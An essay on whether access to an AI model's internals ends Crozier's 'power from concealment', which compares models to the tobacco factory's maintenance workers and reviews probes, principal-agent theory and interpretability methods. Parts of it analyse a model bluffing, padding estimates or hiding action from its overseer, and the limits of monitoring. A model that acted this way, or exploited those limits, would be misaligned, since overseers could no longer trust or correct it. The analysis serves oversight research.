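# Whether access to a model's internals removes the information asymmetry behind organizational power

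## What power does Crozier describe, and what is it to inspect a model?

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. Inside organizations it can be a source of power. A manager who cannot tell how hard a task is, or how well a subordinate is doing it, often has to bargain when, formally, an order should be enough. The French sociologist Michel Crozier (1922–2013) built a theory of organizations around this kind of bargaining. He studied people, whose thoughts an employer cannot inspect. Companies and governments now give a good deal of work to AI models, but whoever holds a model can copy every number it consists of and every number it computes while producing an answer. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from those numbers. Whether their work could remove the kind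 of power Crozier found depends on what that power rests on and how much anyone can learn from the numbers.

### The tobacco monopoly

Crozier began his fieldwork in the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly in 1956 (Musselin, 2024, *Michel Crozier*). He published the results in *Le phénomène bureaucratique* (1963), which appeared in English as *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). He disguised the firm as "the Industrial Monopoly", but Kuty (1997) identifies it as SEITA in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*.

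The monopoly attracted Crozier because its internal life could develop with few of the usual outside pressures. It had no competitors, and a separate administration handled the commercial side. In *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Brazilian edition of the book, he treats it as something close to a natural experiment. The monopoly ran thirty factories with about 10,000 workers and more than 2,000 other staff. Crozier's team studied three factories in and around Paris closely, interviewing a sample of the production workers, half of the maintenance workers and all of the supervisors. They then surveyed two thirds of the thirty factories more quickly and found much the same.

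Three groups worked on the shop floor. Each workshop had 60 to 120 production workers, most of them women, who ran the machines. *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case based on Crozier's study, describes about a dozen maintenance workers who set, serviced and repaired the machines, each with sole charge of three. Supervisors kept the accounts of output and materials and moved workers between posts. On the organization chart, the supervisors ran the workshop, but the maintenance workers reported to the factory's technical engineer.

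Rules fixed almost everything these people did. Headquarters in Paris set the output norms. Each category of staff had its own route of entry, and hardly anyone moved between categories. A vacant post went to the volunteer with the most seniority, and if nobody volunteered, the newest worker in the shop had to take it. The same rule covered promotions, changes in production plans and long absences. If there was the slightest doubt about a supervisor's reading of the rule, the union delegates took the matter to the assistant director. Even the director could not hire, dismiss or choose his subordinates. Supervisors therefore had very little to grant or withhold, and their relations with the production workers were friendly and rather indifferent.

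Machine breakdowns were the exception. The raw material varied, the machines needed constant adjustment, and they stopped often. The rules specified in detail what would happen to the workers after a stoppage, but they could not determine when a machine would stop or how long the repair would take. A short stop was a nuisance for the women on the machine. A longer one meant working harder afterwards to make up the lost output, a spell in a side workshop on worse-paid jobs that nobody wanted, or a reshuffle of posts by seniority that could break up a team. (Crozier's book and the teaching case differ on which of these penalties began at the ninety-minute mark.) Only the maintenance worker, not the supervisor, could spare them this. According to Crozier, the production workers tried to get the best treatment they could from him, and he made use of that.

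In the survey reported in *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, only 33 percent of the production workers agreed that the maintenance men did what they could to repair a stopped machine quickly. Yet three quarters of the production workers said they got on well with their own maintenance man. They complained instead about the maintenance staff in general, and Kuty takes this gap as a sign of hostility that people found hard to voice. Maintenance workers and supervisors criticized each other more openly. Nearly half of the maintenance workers called the supervisors incompetent. A third of the supervisors said the same of the maintenance workers, and another third declined to answer.

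The maintenance workers also protected their advantage by getting the plans and instructions for the machines removed from the workshops. The researchers found no written guide to setting, servicing or repairing a machine in any of the three factories, although headquarters had such manuals. Newcomers learned the work slowly from older colleagues, which the younger men who had worked in private industry resented. Nobody explained repairs to outsiders, and the one offence the maintenance men would not forgive was a production worker trying to adjust her own machine. Crozier adds that other factories, in France and abroad, coped far better with comparable technical problems, so the raw material cannot fully explain why breakdowns mattered so much in the monopoly.

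An incident that Kuty quotes from the book shows how secure the maintenance workers' position was. A new supervisor had come from private industry and, unusually, knew machines. When an important installation in his workshop failed, the maintenance worker took off a few parts, checked some connections and announced a serious fault that would halt production until he found its cause. The supervisor quarrelled with him, looked for himself, and found a much smaller problem caused by poor upkeep of one part. He wanted the worker punished as an example to others. His section head tried to calm him down. The technical engineer refused to listen and told him such matters were not his business. The director heard him out, thanked him warmly for his zeal, and said there was not enough proof to act on.

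The director later told the researchers that if he had punished the man, the entire maintenance service would have gone on strike with the engineer's support, which could easily have paralysed the factory. He thought Paris would probably not have stood up to the unions over such a small and ambiguous matter. The supervisor had seen through the false diagnosis, but that changed nothing, and he left the monopoly soon afterwards. Ignorance therefore cannot have been the only constraint on the director.

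The unions strengthened the maintenance workers' hold. Three quarters of the production workers paid dues to one of two unions, and maintenance workers held the responsible posts in both. A strike was sure to succeed if the maintenance workers joined it and very likely to fail if they didn't. The production workers believed, with some reason, that they owed their seniority rules and their independence from the hierarchy to this alliance, and they put up with the maintenance men in return. But Crozier also describes limits on the maintenance men's power. Nobody recognized it as legitimate, they felt insecure in it, and pressure from the other workers restrained them. The machine operators' complaints about them were more about the past than the present.

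Crozier found the same pattern in the manager's offices. The assistant director, a graduate of the elite École Polytechnique, nominally outranked the technical engineer but could not check his work. The engineers did all they could to keep their own role ill-defined and dependent on experience, even when this gave them more to do.

### From one factory to a general claim

Crozier takes his definition of power from the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise have done. If every problem in an organization had one best solution, as the early advocates of scientific management believed, everyone's conduct would follow from that solution and everyone else could predict it. No one could bargain by threatening to do less, or to do something else, so power relations would have no basis. The monopoly came about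 as close to this as a real organization can, and the people who held power there were those who did the one activity that nobody could prescribe. Crozier concludes that in such a setting, being predictable is a sure mark of inferiority.

In chapter 7 of the book, "The Bureaucratic System of Organization", Crozier turns this into a general argument. It starts with managers who write impersonal rules for tasks and careers to rid their organization of favouritism and personal dependence. The rules never cover everything. French public employees showed this in the *grève du zèle*, when they paralysed a service by following every instruction to the letter.

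Somebody still has to decide the cases that the rules leave open. To shield these decisions from personal pressure, the organization moves them up the hierarchy, away from the people they affect. The people who decide therefore don't know the problem first-hand, and the officers who do have no authority to adjust or experiment. Musselin reports that Crozier had already found this separation at the Paris postal cheque centre, which he studied from 1954. The people who held the information there had no interest in passing it on to those who made the decisions.

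Even together, rules and centralization leave a few matters uncertain, and whoever controls one of these matters gains power over the people it affects. Crozier calls this power "parallel" because it develops beside the official hierarchy and usually outside it. He claims that "parallel power increases in direct ratio to its rarity". The chapter gives little argument for this, but one is easy to supply. When much is uncertain, most people control something that others need, so their dependencies partly offset one another. Once nearly everything is settled, only a few people still have something to bargain with, and they can demand a lot in return. Crozier's examples are low-ranking employees in French agencies whose opinion can decide important affairs because of the position they happen to hold in an over-regulated system.

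Crozier based his model on two case studies and a stock of similar examples, all French, and he acknowledges that the national character of his data limits the model. He did not measure how much more each uncertainty is worth when fewer remain, so it seems safest to read him as claiming only that its worth increases, and to leave the size of the effect open.

Crozier expects experts to gain most, because nobody can lay down their work in detail. He writes in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* that "the more narrowly the organization is regulated, the greater the independence of the experts", but only "as long as their own task cannot be rationalized". A footnote elsewhere in the book describes a case where this condition failed. Certain experts in a provincial administration had power because their decisions required considerable technical skill, but they lost it when someone else's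 better methods made those decisions routine. Crozier reports that the bargaining power ended up with an official who worked beside them. The official's job was quite elementary, but it touched on the reactions of the public, which nobody could foresee and which could damage the administration's reputation.

Other people resent parallel power, so they call for even more rules and centralization, the only remedies the system offers. Crozier calls this a vicious circle. If he is right about rarity, these remedies also raise the value of any uncertainty that remains. For example, a director who regulated everything in the workshop except repairs would give the repairman more power.

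None of this requires deliberate scheming. Musselin stresses that a "strategy" in Crozier's sense is something the analyst reconstructs afterwards from what people did and the constraints they were under, and that the people themselves are rarely conscious of it. Critics who accused Crozier of seeing schemers everywhere therefore misread him. When the subordinate is an AI model, we can ask what position it occupies, and who depends on it for what, before settling whether it has intentions.

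Crozier and his colleague Erhard Friedberg extended the argument beyond bureaucracies in *Actors and Systems* (Crozier and Friedberg, 1980), first published in French in 1977. They call uncertainty "the basic resource in any kind of bargaining". People whose situation, resources or competence let them cope with a problem's uncertainties have an advantage over those who can't. In this vocabulary, a zone of uncertainty is a matter that affects others in the organization, that no rule settles, and that some person or group controls.

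The book also separates two kinds of uncertainty. "Objective" uncertainties come from the problem itself, including the technology, the market, and the constraints that nobody can change in the short run. "Artificial" uncertainties come from how people have organized the work, for instance from the distribution of authority, information channels, and legal constraints. Any formal rule can be an artificial source of uncertainty because supervisors and subordinates can each bargain with it, by insisting on it or letting it lapse. The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner had already noticed this bargaining in a study that Crozier discusses.

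The tobacco factories had both kinds. The uneven raw material and unreliable machines were objective. The lack of manuals in the workshop, the exclusive right to touch the machines, and the rule that a long stoppage meant lost earnings were artificial. Headquarters in Paris could in principle have sent the manuals back, but it could not have made the tobacco uniform by order. Crozier and Friedberg do not think the line between the two is fixed, since people can change even technical constraints over a long enough period. They also warn against trying to abolish power altogether. An organization that tries too hard to suppress the "natural" power that grows out of its problems risks increasing artificial power to an unbearable degree, while one that does too little ends up with a maze of privileges.

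Crozier and Friedberg wrote in 1977 that problems without uncertainty are not really human problems and that automatic devices can deal with them. That was a fair account of what machines did in organizations at the time. But the language models of the 2020s take on work for which nobody can write complete rules, such as repairing a program, reviewing a contract or planning an experiment. In Crozier's terms, this is the kind of expert work that gives whoever does it bargaining power.

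### Weights, activations and probes

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, a computer runs the model, picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. An AI agent is a language model combined with ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes.

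The model consists mostly of numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The weights start out random. During training, a program has the model predict the next token in a huge amount of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later rounds of training shift the weights to favour answers the developer wants. Engineers choose the general design and the training material, but nobody sets individual weights by hand. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the model runs.

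Activations are the numbers that the model computes from a particular text while it runs. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, which are stages of the calculation with their own weights. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and its vectors have 12,288 numbers each. In most language models, a layer brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, then transforms each vector separately. It adds the results to the vector and passes the sum on. The model uses the last layer's vector for the final token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities.

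GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the vector that leaves each one contains 12,288 numbers. Keeping only these vectors gives about 1.2 million numbers for each token the model reads, and more than a billion for a text of a thousand tokens.

Weights and activations together are what people mean by a model's internals. Anyone who has the weights can record all the activations, run the same text through again, change one number in the middle of the calculation and see what happens to the answer. No employer has ever been able to do anything of the sort with an employee. (A customer who reaches a model only through a website cannot do it either, as the weights stay with the company that runs it.)

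An inspector can have all of a model's numbers without understanding them. In the tobacco monopoly, manuals existed, but the problem was that they were in Paris. No such manual exists for a language model, because nobody designed the calculation in detail. An inspector can learn nothing from a single weight by itself, such as a value of 0.0173 in the fortieth layer, because its contribution depends on billions of other weights and on the text being processed. A complete recording of one run shows exactly which multiplications led to one answer, but it does not explain in usable terms why the model gave that answer or what it would do with a different request. For that, the inspector needs a description that is much shorter than the calculation and still true to it.

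Researchers have several ways of looking for such descriptions, and the simplest to explain is the probe. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that someone trains to read one property from the activations. Say the property is whether a statement is false. The researcher collects some thousands of statements, labels each one true or false, and runs them all through the model. For each statement the researcher saves one vector of activations, *h*, from a chosen layer, usually at the last token. The probe then computes

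$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*, *w·h* is the sum that results from multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and *b* is a single number. The formula turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the statement is false. Training the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that bring *p* close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones. The model's own weights do not change. The researcher then tries the probe on statements it has not met before.

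Suppose it gets 95 percent of these right. The researcher has learned that this layer's activations contain information that separates the true statements from the false ones in the test, and that a weighted sum can extract it. But the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with falsehood in the collection, such as odd word combinations or the word "not". Trying it on a very different set of statements, such as arithmetic instead of geography, helps to check this. The result also does not show that the model uses the information to produce its answer. To test that, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. Finally, because people have to label the examples, a probe of this sort can look only for a property that they have already thought of and can recognize in at least some cases.

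If a model takes the place of the maintenance worker, its overseer, the person or organization responsible for its conduct, takes the place of the factory director. The overseer gives the model work that no rule fully prescribes and that the overseer cannot easily check, so the conditions for a zone of uncertainty seem to be present. But this overseer can record everything that happens inside the model and read at least some of it. Does such access remove the information asymmetry between the two? If it does, does the model lose all its power, or only the part that depended on concealment, keeping whatever power comes from being needed?

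## Would seeing what a subordinate thinks end that power?

There is a good case that it would. A subordinate can bluff only if the superior doesn't know something, such as how long a job takes, how hard the subordinate is working or what he would do if his terms were refused. The maintenance men in the tobacco monopoly kept all of this to themselves. An overseer who holds a model's weights can investigate each of these directly. If a model estimates that repairing a program will take two days, the overseer can search its activations for signs of a shorter estimate. To find out what the model would do if its request were refused, the overseer can put a copy in the same state, refuse the request and watch. If the result is unwelcome, the overseer can change the weights and try again. The copy keeps no memory of the trial unless someone saves one for it, so it cannot learn to behave differently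 next time. Because the overseer can test in private, as often as it likes, whether a threat is genuine, making one gives the model little power.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose published an early version of this argument in September 2023. Her essay *AI pause will likely backfire* mostly argues against a moratorium on AI research, but one part sets out what she called the white box argument. Human brains are black boxes, she wrote, because nobody can observe most of what goes on in them. Scanners pick up only coarse traces of electrical activity and blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and children often do the opposite of what they are told. She called a neural network a white box because its developers can easily read and change every number in it.

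Belrose relies most on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's weights in training. The computer finds each adjustment by working backwards through the model's whole calculation, so any secret plan is part of what it adjusts. If a model were planning to kill its users, she argued, gradient descent would almost certainly make the plan less likely, because training favours the simplest solution that performs well and such a plan does nothing to earn good ratings. *AI is easy to control*, which she wrote with Quintin Pope later that year, expands on this argument and adds that developers can run many experiments on a model and reset its memory each time, which psychologists cannot do with human subjects.

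The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, asked everyone to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box", which mean different things in different fields. He proposed two facts that both sides could accept. One is Belrose's point that developers have a kind of access to a language model that nobody has even to a mouse's brain. The other is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" to some prompt. By contrast, an aeroplane's designers can probably explain fairly quickly why it tends to pitch left when the air pressure is unusually low, and an operating system's programmers can often explain its behaviour in minutes.

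Both facts are true, but the second weakens the case for yes less than it might seem to. A director who suspects a bluff needs to know whether the mechanic believes what he is saying, not how his brain produces sentences. Similarly, someone might be able to tell whether a model believes what it is saying long before anyone can explain the model as a whole.

Gradient descent gives the case weaker support. It pushes a model towards whatever gets a good score from the people or programs judging its output. Bluffing can raise that score a lot, unlike plotting murder. If the overseer can't tell that two days is too long, and rewards the model for finishing on time, training will reinforce the padded estimate. Belrose's argument works best for hidden plans that bring no advantage in training, whereas the maintenance men's secrets benefited them every week.

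Byrnes also doubted that the experiments would stay repeatable. Current language models keep the same weights while they work, but a person's brain changes constantly, and he expected powerful future AI to be like people in this respect. After reading even a newspaper, such a system would differ slightly from the one its developers had tested. He granted that many of the optimistic claims seem plausible if developers keep training AI much as they train language models, though he thought the same of some pessimistic claims.

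### A mechanic whose mind the director can read

An invented example can help show what a director would gain if he could read a subordinate's thoughts perfectly. A factory loses 10,000 for every day that a machine stands still. The in-house mechanic needs one day to repair it but tells the director that he needs two. The only other person who could do the repair is an outsider, who would need three days. The example ignores what either of them charges.

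The stoppage costs 20,000 if the director believes the mechanic. If the director can read the mechanic's mind, he finds out about the false day and saves 10,000. That 10,000 measures the mechanic's *power from concealment*, which is what a subordinate gains because the superior cannot tell what the subordinate intends, knows or could do.

But the director still needs the repair. It would cost 30,000 with the outsider and costs 10,000 with an honest mechanic, so the mechanic's cooperation is worth 20,000 to the factory, even if the director knows everything the mechanic thinks. This is *power from being needed*, which a subordinate gains because nobody else can do the work in time, however much the superior can see.

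| Situation | Cost of the stoppage | What the mechanic could still demand before the outsider became cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| The director believes "two days" | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| The director reads the mechanic's mind | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The outsider does the repair | 30,000 | nothing |

Each row adds up to 30,000, the cost of calling in the outsider. Because the director can call in the outsider, the mechanic can't cost the factory more than that, whatever the director knows. Before the director could read his mind, the mechanic took half of his possible gain as an idle day without having to ask for it, but now he would have to ask for all of it. The director also now knows, awkwardly for him, that the mechanic is two days faster than the outsider, rather than one as he had thought.

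Having to ask openly is still a loss for the mechanic. Crozier reports that nobody in the monopoly regarded the maintenance men's power as legitimate, so the men would probably have had trouble defending an explicit price for it. Mind reading would also expose the lowest price the mechanic would accept. If he demands 15,000 but would rather do the job for his ordinary wage than be out of work, a director who knows this can confidently refuse the demand.

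The two sources of power are therefore not perfectly separate. The 20,000 is a ceiling, and perfect reading also removes whatever part of it the mechanic could get only by bluffing about a refusal, but it doesn't weaken a refusal he means. The director of the tobacco factory believed that his maintenance service would strike if he punished one of its men. If he was right, reading their minds would only have confirmed that they would strike.

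How the two sources compare depends on the director's alternatives to the mechanic. If the outsider needed thirty days, reading the mechanic's mind would still save 10,000, but his cooperation would be worth 290,000. If a second mechanic on the staff could also do the repair in a day, and the director knew it, the lie would fail and the first mechanic's cooperation would have no special value.

### Hidden information and hidden action

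Economists study the concealed part of this in principal-agent theory. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more than the principal does and whose interests may differ. With *hidden information*, the agent knows something relevant before the principal takes him on, such as how good he is at the work. This can lead to adverse selection, as in the standard example of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. With *hidden action*, the principal can't see what the agent does after accepting the task. The agent may then do less than he should, which economists call moral hazard.

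Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A good find brings the employer 2,000 and a poor one 500. The chance of a good find is two thirds if the worker tries hard and one third if he shirks. The employer sees the gold but not the effort. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to try, so the employer sets the wage at zero and takes in 1,000 on average. A bonus of 100 for each good find gets the worker to try, and raises the employer's average takings to about 1,433 after the bonus is paid.

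The same figures show how much the worker gains from being unobserved. Trying hard raises his chance of the bonus by one third, which is worth about 33 to him, so he tries hard only if he would accept that much or less for the effort. He collects the bonus two times out of three, or 67 on average. An employer who could watch him would have to pay only for the effort and would save at least 33. Economists call the worker's gain an information rent, and perfect observation eliminates it.

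LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also notes the general result that when principal and agent have the same information, the principal in the idealised model can design a contract that makes the agent serve her interests even if their goals differ. However, such models commonly let the principal make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which gives her nearly all the bargaining power by assumption. Nobody in the model holds out for anything like the mechanic's 20,000. Principal-agent theory therefore supports a yes for power that comes from concealment, but it is a poor guide to power that comes from being needed.

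LaCroix lists a third problem, non-verifiability, where a principal can observe something but a third party such as a court or regulator can't confirm it. The supervisor in the tobacco monopoly who found the real fault behind a false diagnosis was in roughly this position, because the director told him there wasn't enough proof to act. An engineer who detects deception in a model's activations may be in the same position if they can't convince anyone else.

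Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole come closer to Crozier in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent have to choose among several projects, some of them so bad that neither would pick one blindly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. Each can raise this probability by putting in more effort. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because she expects to do better that way than by choosing nothing. The probability that the agent in effect decides is therefore

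$$(1-E)\,e$$

When *E* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.5, the subordinate decides 30 percent of the time, although he has no right to decide anything. If *E* rises to 1, he loses his real authority, however much he knows.

The better informed the principal is, the less reason the agent has to find anything out. If *E* is the probability that the principal is informed, and the agent's favourite project is worth *b* to him, then each extra bit of probability that he becomes informed is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him. He stops when the burden of more effort would exceed that gain. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the principal may do better to take on so much other work that she can't check everything, or to give up the formal right to decide.

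To add mind reading to the model, suppose the principal can read whatever the agent has learned. She then picks her own favourite whenever either of them is informed, so he loses all his real authority. If her favourite is worth only a fraction *β* of *b* to him, his incentive to look into the projects falls from (1 − *E*)*b* to (1 − *E*)*βb*, and he may stop learning anything useful to her.

This drawback probably doesn't apply to AI models. A person slackens because effort is a burden. A model's effort depends on its training and on how much computation someone pays for, so an overseer can overrule it every time without necessarily getting less work from it. In this respect, the case for reading a subordinate's mind is stronger for models than for people. But the agent in Aghion and Tirole's economic model never refuses to carry out a project, so their model too leaves out the power that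 comes from being needed.

### AI agents in the role of the economists' agent

In the law article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this theory to AI and finds an information asymmetry both before and after delegation. Beforehand, a user may not know whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialized business task. Afterwards, the user may be unable to tell whether it did the task well. Kolt's main example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the permitted kinds of transaction, so the agent has to choose these itself.

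The user in this example could read the agent's entire plan and still not know whether it was a good one. Kolt compares the difficulty to judging an investment adviser, since at the time of the advice there may be no standard to judge it by. He also quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought that a principal can never hope to check an agent completely, because the agent "has been selected for his specialized knowledge". Arrow was writing about people, but his reason does not depend on their thoughts being private. A patient who could read a surgeon's mind would find a great deal of surgery in it and still not be able to tell whether the surgeon was right. (Whether experts could learn enough from a model to judge it is a harder matter.)

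Some failures involve no secret. Kolt points out that AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent, like a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar situation. Reading such a model's internals may reveal no lie, since they contain no better answer than the one it gave. At most, an overseer might find signs of uncertainty, which would be useful.

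Human agents have a legal duty to tell their principals relevant facts that they know or should know. Kolt also asks what it would mean to hold an AI agent to that duty. Finding out what a model "knows" is an open scientific problem, so reading its internals would be valuable even if the model were not deceptive.

*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the theory to developers and users who have to rely on a model. It compares the model's hidden actions to those of project managers who work largely unsupervised, and suggests monitoring as a remedy, for example by verifying the model's output. Rauba and colleagues doubt that monitoring is enough. They consider systems in which one AI agent hands out subtasks to others, and find three sources of asymmetry. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so a subordinate has read things that the supervising agent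 has not. A subordinate often explains a decision after the fact, and the supervisor usually doesn't see the reasoning that led to it. Finally, one can read the model's weights, but it is difficult to work out what calculation they perform.

An overseer with full access could remove much of the first two uncertainties. In Crozier and Friedberg's terms, these are largely artificial, because whoever built the system decided which text and reasoning to pass on. The third comes from how neural networks work and is harder to change. Rauba and colleagues add that the written reasoning may become less useful if more advanced models do more of their reasoning in activations instead of words.

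One objection is that, even when the material is readable, monitoring works well only if the supervisor can check intermediate work with little effort. Supervisors who delegate often can't. A supervisor who goes through every step of a subordinate's work saves little effort by delegating it.

Sometimes the company running a model has something to hide even though the model doesn't. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) looks at AI agents that charge by the token. The operator can earn more by making answers longer or letting the agent "overthink" simple problems, and can save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Even perfect insight into a model's activations doesn't help a customer who can't tell which model produced the answer. The paper works out how a customer should set the payment and at what rate the operator switches from one model to another. Its figures come from six pairs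 of openly available models on mathematics problems and a broader set of exam questions. When simple learning programs played customer and operator, they arrived at contracts and choices close to the predicted ones.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models behave like the agents in the theory. In its game, one model can spend effort on queries whose answers mainly help the next model in the team. The game penalizes this effort, which teammates can barely observe. The design measures separately whether the model gets the information, whether it passes it on and whether the information is used. The paper also describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025) in which language models played employers and workers. The models preferred enforceable incentives to contracts based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to what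 the theory predicts. This is some evidence that the theory fits language models, although the researchers assigned the penalties and rewards, and a model in ordinary use may have no comparable reason to save effort.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) describes a user who relies on a permanent AI assistant but can't see its active commitments, uncertainties, unfinished plans or conflicts in its memory. A log may show that the assistant sent a message but not why sending it seemed appropriate. Ferreira writes that interpretability "may reduce part of this asymmetry" by adding evidence about the model's internal computation. He does not regard it as complete access, and he wants it used alongside logs, explanations, policy records and outside controls.

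Ferreira's paper is theoretical, so "part" is his judgement, and he doesn't estimate how large that part is. But his list supports that judgement, because tool failures, stored memories and the activity of other agents lie partly outside any single model's activations. Ordinary software could record most of them, but someone who studied only the model's internals would miss them.

LaCroix adds that better access for a developer does not mean better access for everyone else. Developers control the design, the data and the tools to interpret a system, while the people it affects often cannot inspect it or challenge its decisions. If only the company can use an interpretability tool, it could learn more about its model and increase the information asymmetry between itself and the public.

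### Workplaces where managers gained a better view

No employer has read a worker's mind, but some have been able to watch the work much more closely. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) studied a factory in southern China, at the time the second largest mobile phone factory in the world, where managers could watch the production lines across open floors. Bernstein first placed students there as ordinary workers. Their colleagues soon taught them to follow the official procedure when a manager was watching and to use quicker methods the rest of the time. Much of what the workers hid was good for output, but explaining it would have taken time and might have got them into trouble. One worker said they could get far more done if someone hung curtains around the line.

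Bernstein picked four of 32 production lines at random, put curtains around them and followed all the lines for about five months. On the curtained lines, defect-free units per hour rose by roughly 10 to 15 percent. The workers behind a curtain could still see one another, and the factory still had its output figures.

The open floor had evidently not given managers the knowledge they thought they were getting. Workers had responded to it by putting on a show, which reduced output. But four lines is a small number, and the curtains also shut out distractions and may have drawn the teams together, so one cannot attribute the whole gain to workers no longer hiding what they did. Novelty alone seems unlikely to explain an effect that lasted for months.

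Bernstein's managers were watching hands and faces, which people can control. A manager who could read minds would have discovered the quicker methods on the first day. The experiment is therefore a warning about access that the watched party can adapt to, and researchers would have to test whether access to a model's activations is of that kind. The effect of better knowledge also depends on what managers do with it. If Bernstein's managers had found the shortcuts and banned them, they would have ended the concealment but lost the output the shortcuts produced.

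In David Noble's history of automatic machine tools, *Forces of Production* (1984), managers went further and tried to take over the knowledge itself. Skilled machinists had long decided how to cut a metal part and, largely, how fast. After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate the work. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, so that the machine could repeat them. In numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with Air Force money, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape. Industry chose numerical control. Noble argues that managers liked it partly because it took planning away from the shop floor, whereas record-playback still began with a machinist. The choice also had a technical motive, since the Air Force wanted aircraft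 parts with complicated shapes that were very hard to cut by hand.

Numerical control gave managers a full description of every movement the tool was supposed to make, but they still needed people to run the machines. Raw castings varied, cutting tools wore down and tapes contained mistakes, and somebody had to notice and slow or stop the machine before it ruined an expensive part. An operator who did only what his reduced job required could let the part be ruined. Noble describes how General Electric, after disappointing results with such machines at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, began a programme in 1968 that gave operators much more responsibility and had no foremen in their area. The company ended it in 1975 because, in Noble's account, managers were unwilling to give up that much control.

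This looks much like what Crozier would have predicted. Managers had settled nearly everything in advance, and the operators' power rested on the few things the tape didn't cover. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the operator's judgement was not on the tape. A language model is in some ways more like the other invention, record-playback, which copied a skill without anyone having to put it into words. Whoever owned the tape could make the next hundred parts without the machinist, as long as nothing unexpected happened with the metal. A model's weights are a far better recording, because the model can also respond to the unexpected. The owner of the weights doesn't depend on any one running copy, but may depend heavily on the weights themselves if no other model or person can do the work.

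### The "transparent society"

Crozier did not expect openness to eliminate power. In the introduction to their 1980 book, he and Friedberg list the "transparent society" and the self-management society among "half-baked utopias". They object in a footnote that these ideas leave out any thinking about power, which both men regard as an unavoidable part of human interaction. They consider its hidden counterparts, manipulation and blackmail, unavoidable in any collective endeavour too.

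The remark is too brief to count as an argument, but the pages around it contain several reasons to agree with it. One is that communication, they write, is a basic resource in the struggle for power, and organizations fail to process information that threatens somebody. People who hold information therefore have reason to ration it, and openness depends on people who would lose by it. This does not apply as well to a model whose overseer can copy its activations without asking. But the information still goes to people, who may have their own reasons to ignore it. A manager who has built a department around a model may not want to hear that it is unreliable, just as the tobacco factory's director did not want to act on a correct diagnosis.

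A second reason for doubt is their point that people who can cope with a problem's uncertainties have an advantage. Reading a mind does not by itself change who can cope, and this applies to models as much as to mechanics.

They also give an example in which power shifted although nobody's thoughts had become more visible. Parish priests once faced penalties for leaving the Church. When they could leave without penalty, the bishop lost much of his power over those who stayed, because they now had an alternative. Knowing every priest's mind perfectly would not have helped him much. Similarly, the director with the stopped machine would gain more from a second good mechanic than from reading the first one's mind.

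## What can inspectors read inside a model today?

The director in the example could read his mechanic's mind directly, but someone has to translate a model's activations before an inspector can read them. A probe looks only for a property chosen in advance, so it is little help to a director who doesn't know what his maintenance men are keeping from him. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two methods that don't require choosing a property first. Both turn activations into words, which an auditor can read for anything odd.

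In 2025, Anthropic researchers took a step toward reading a model's internals with circuit tracing. The method uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. Circuit tracing then estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find that Claude Haiku 3.5 picks a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends with it. But features can be difficult to interpret, and the dictionary may not include a feature for what matters.

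### Turning an activation into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe activations. The autoencoder consists of two models, both starting as copies of the model under inspection. The first, the verbalizer, gets a prompt to describe a vector. A program inserts an activation from the inspected model where one token's vector would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from this text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must contain a good deal of the original's information.

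Training tries to make the following error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

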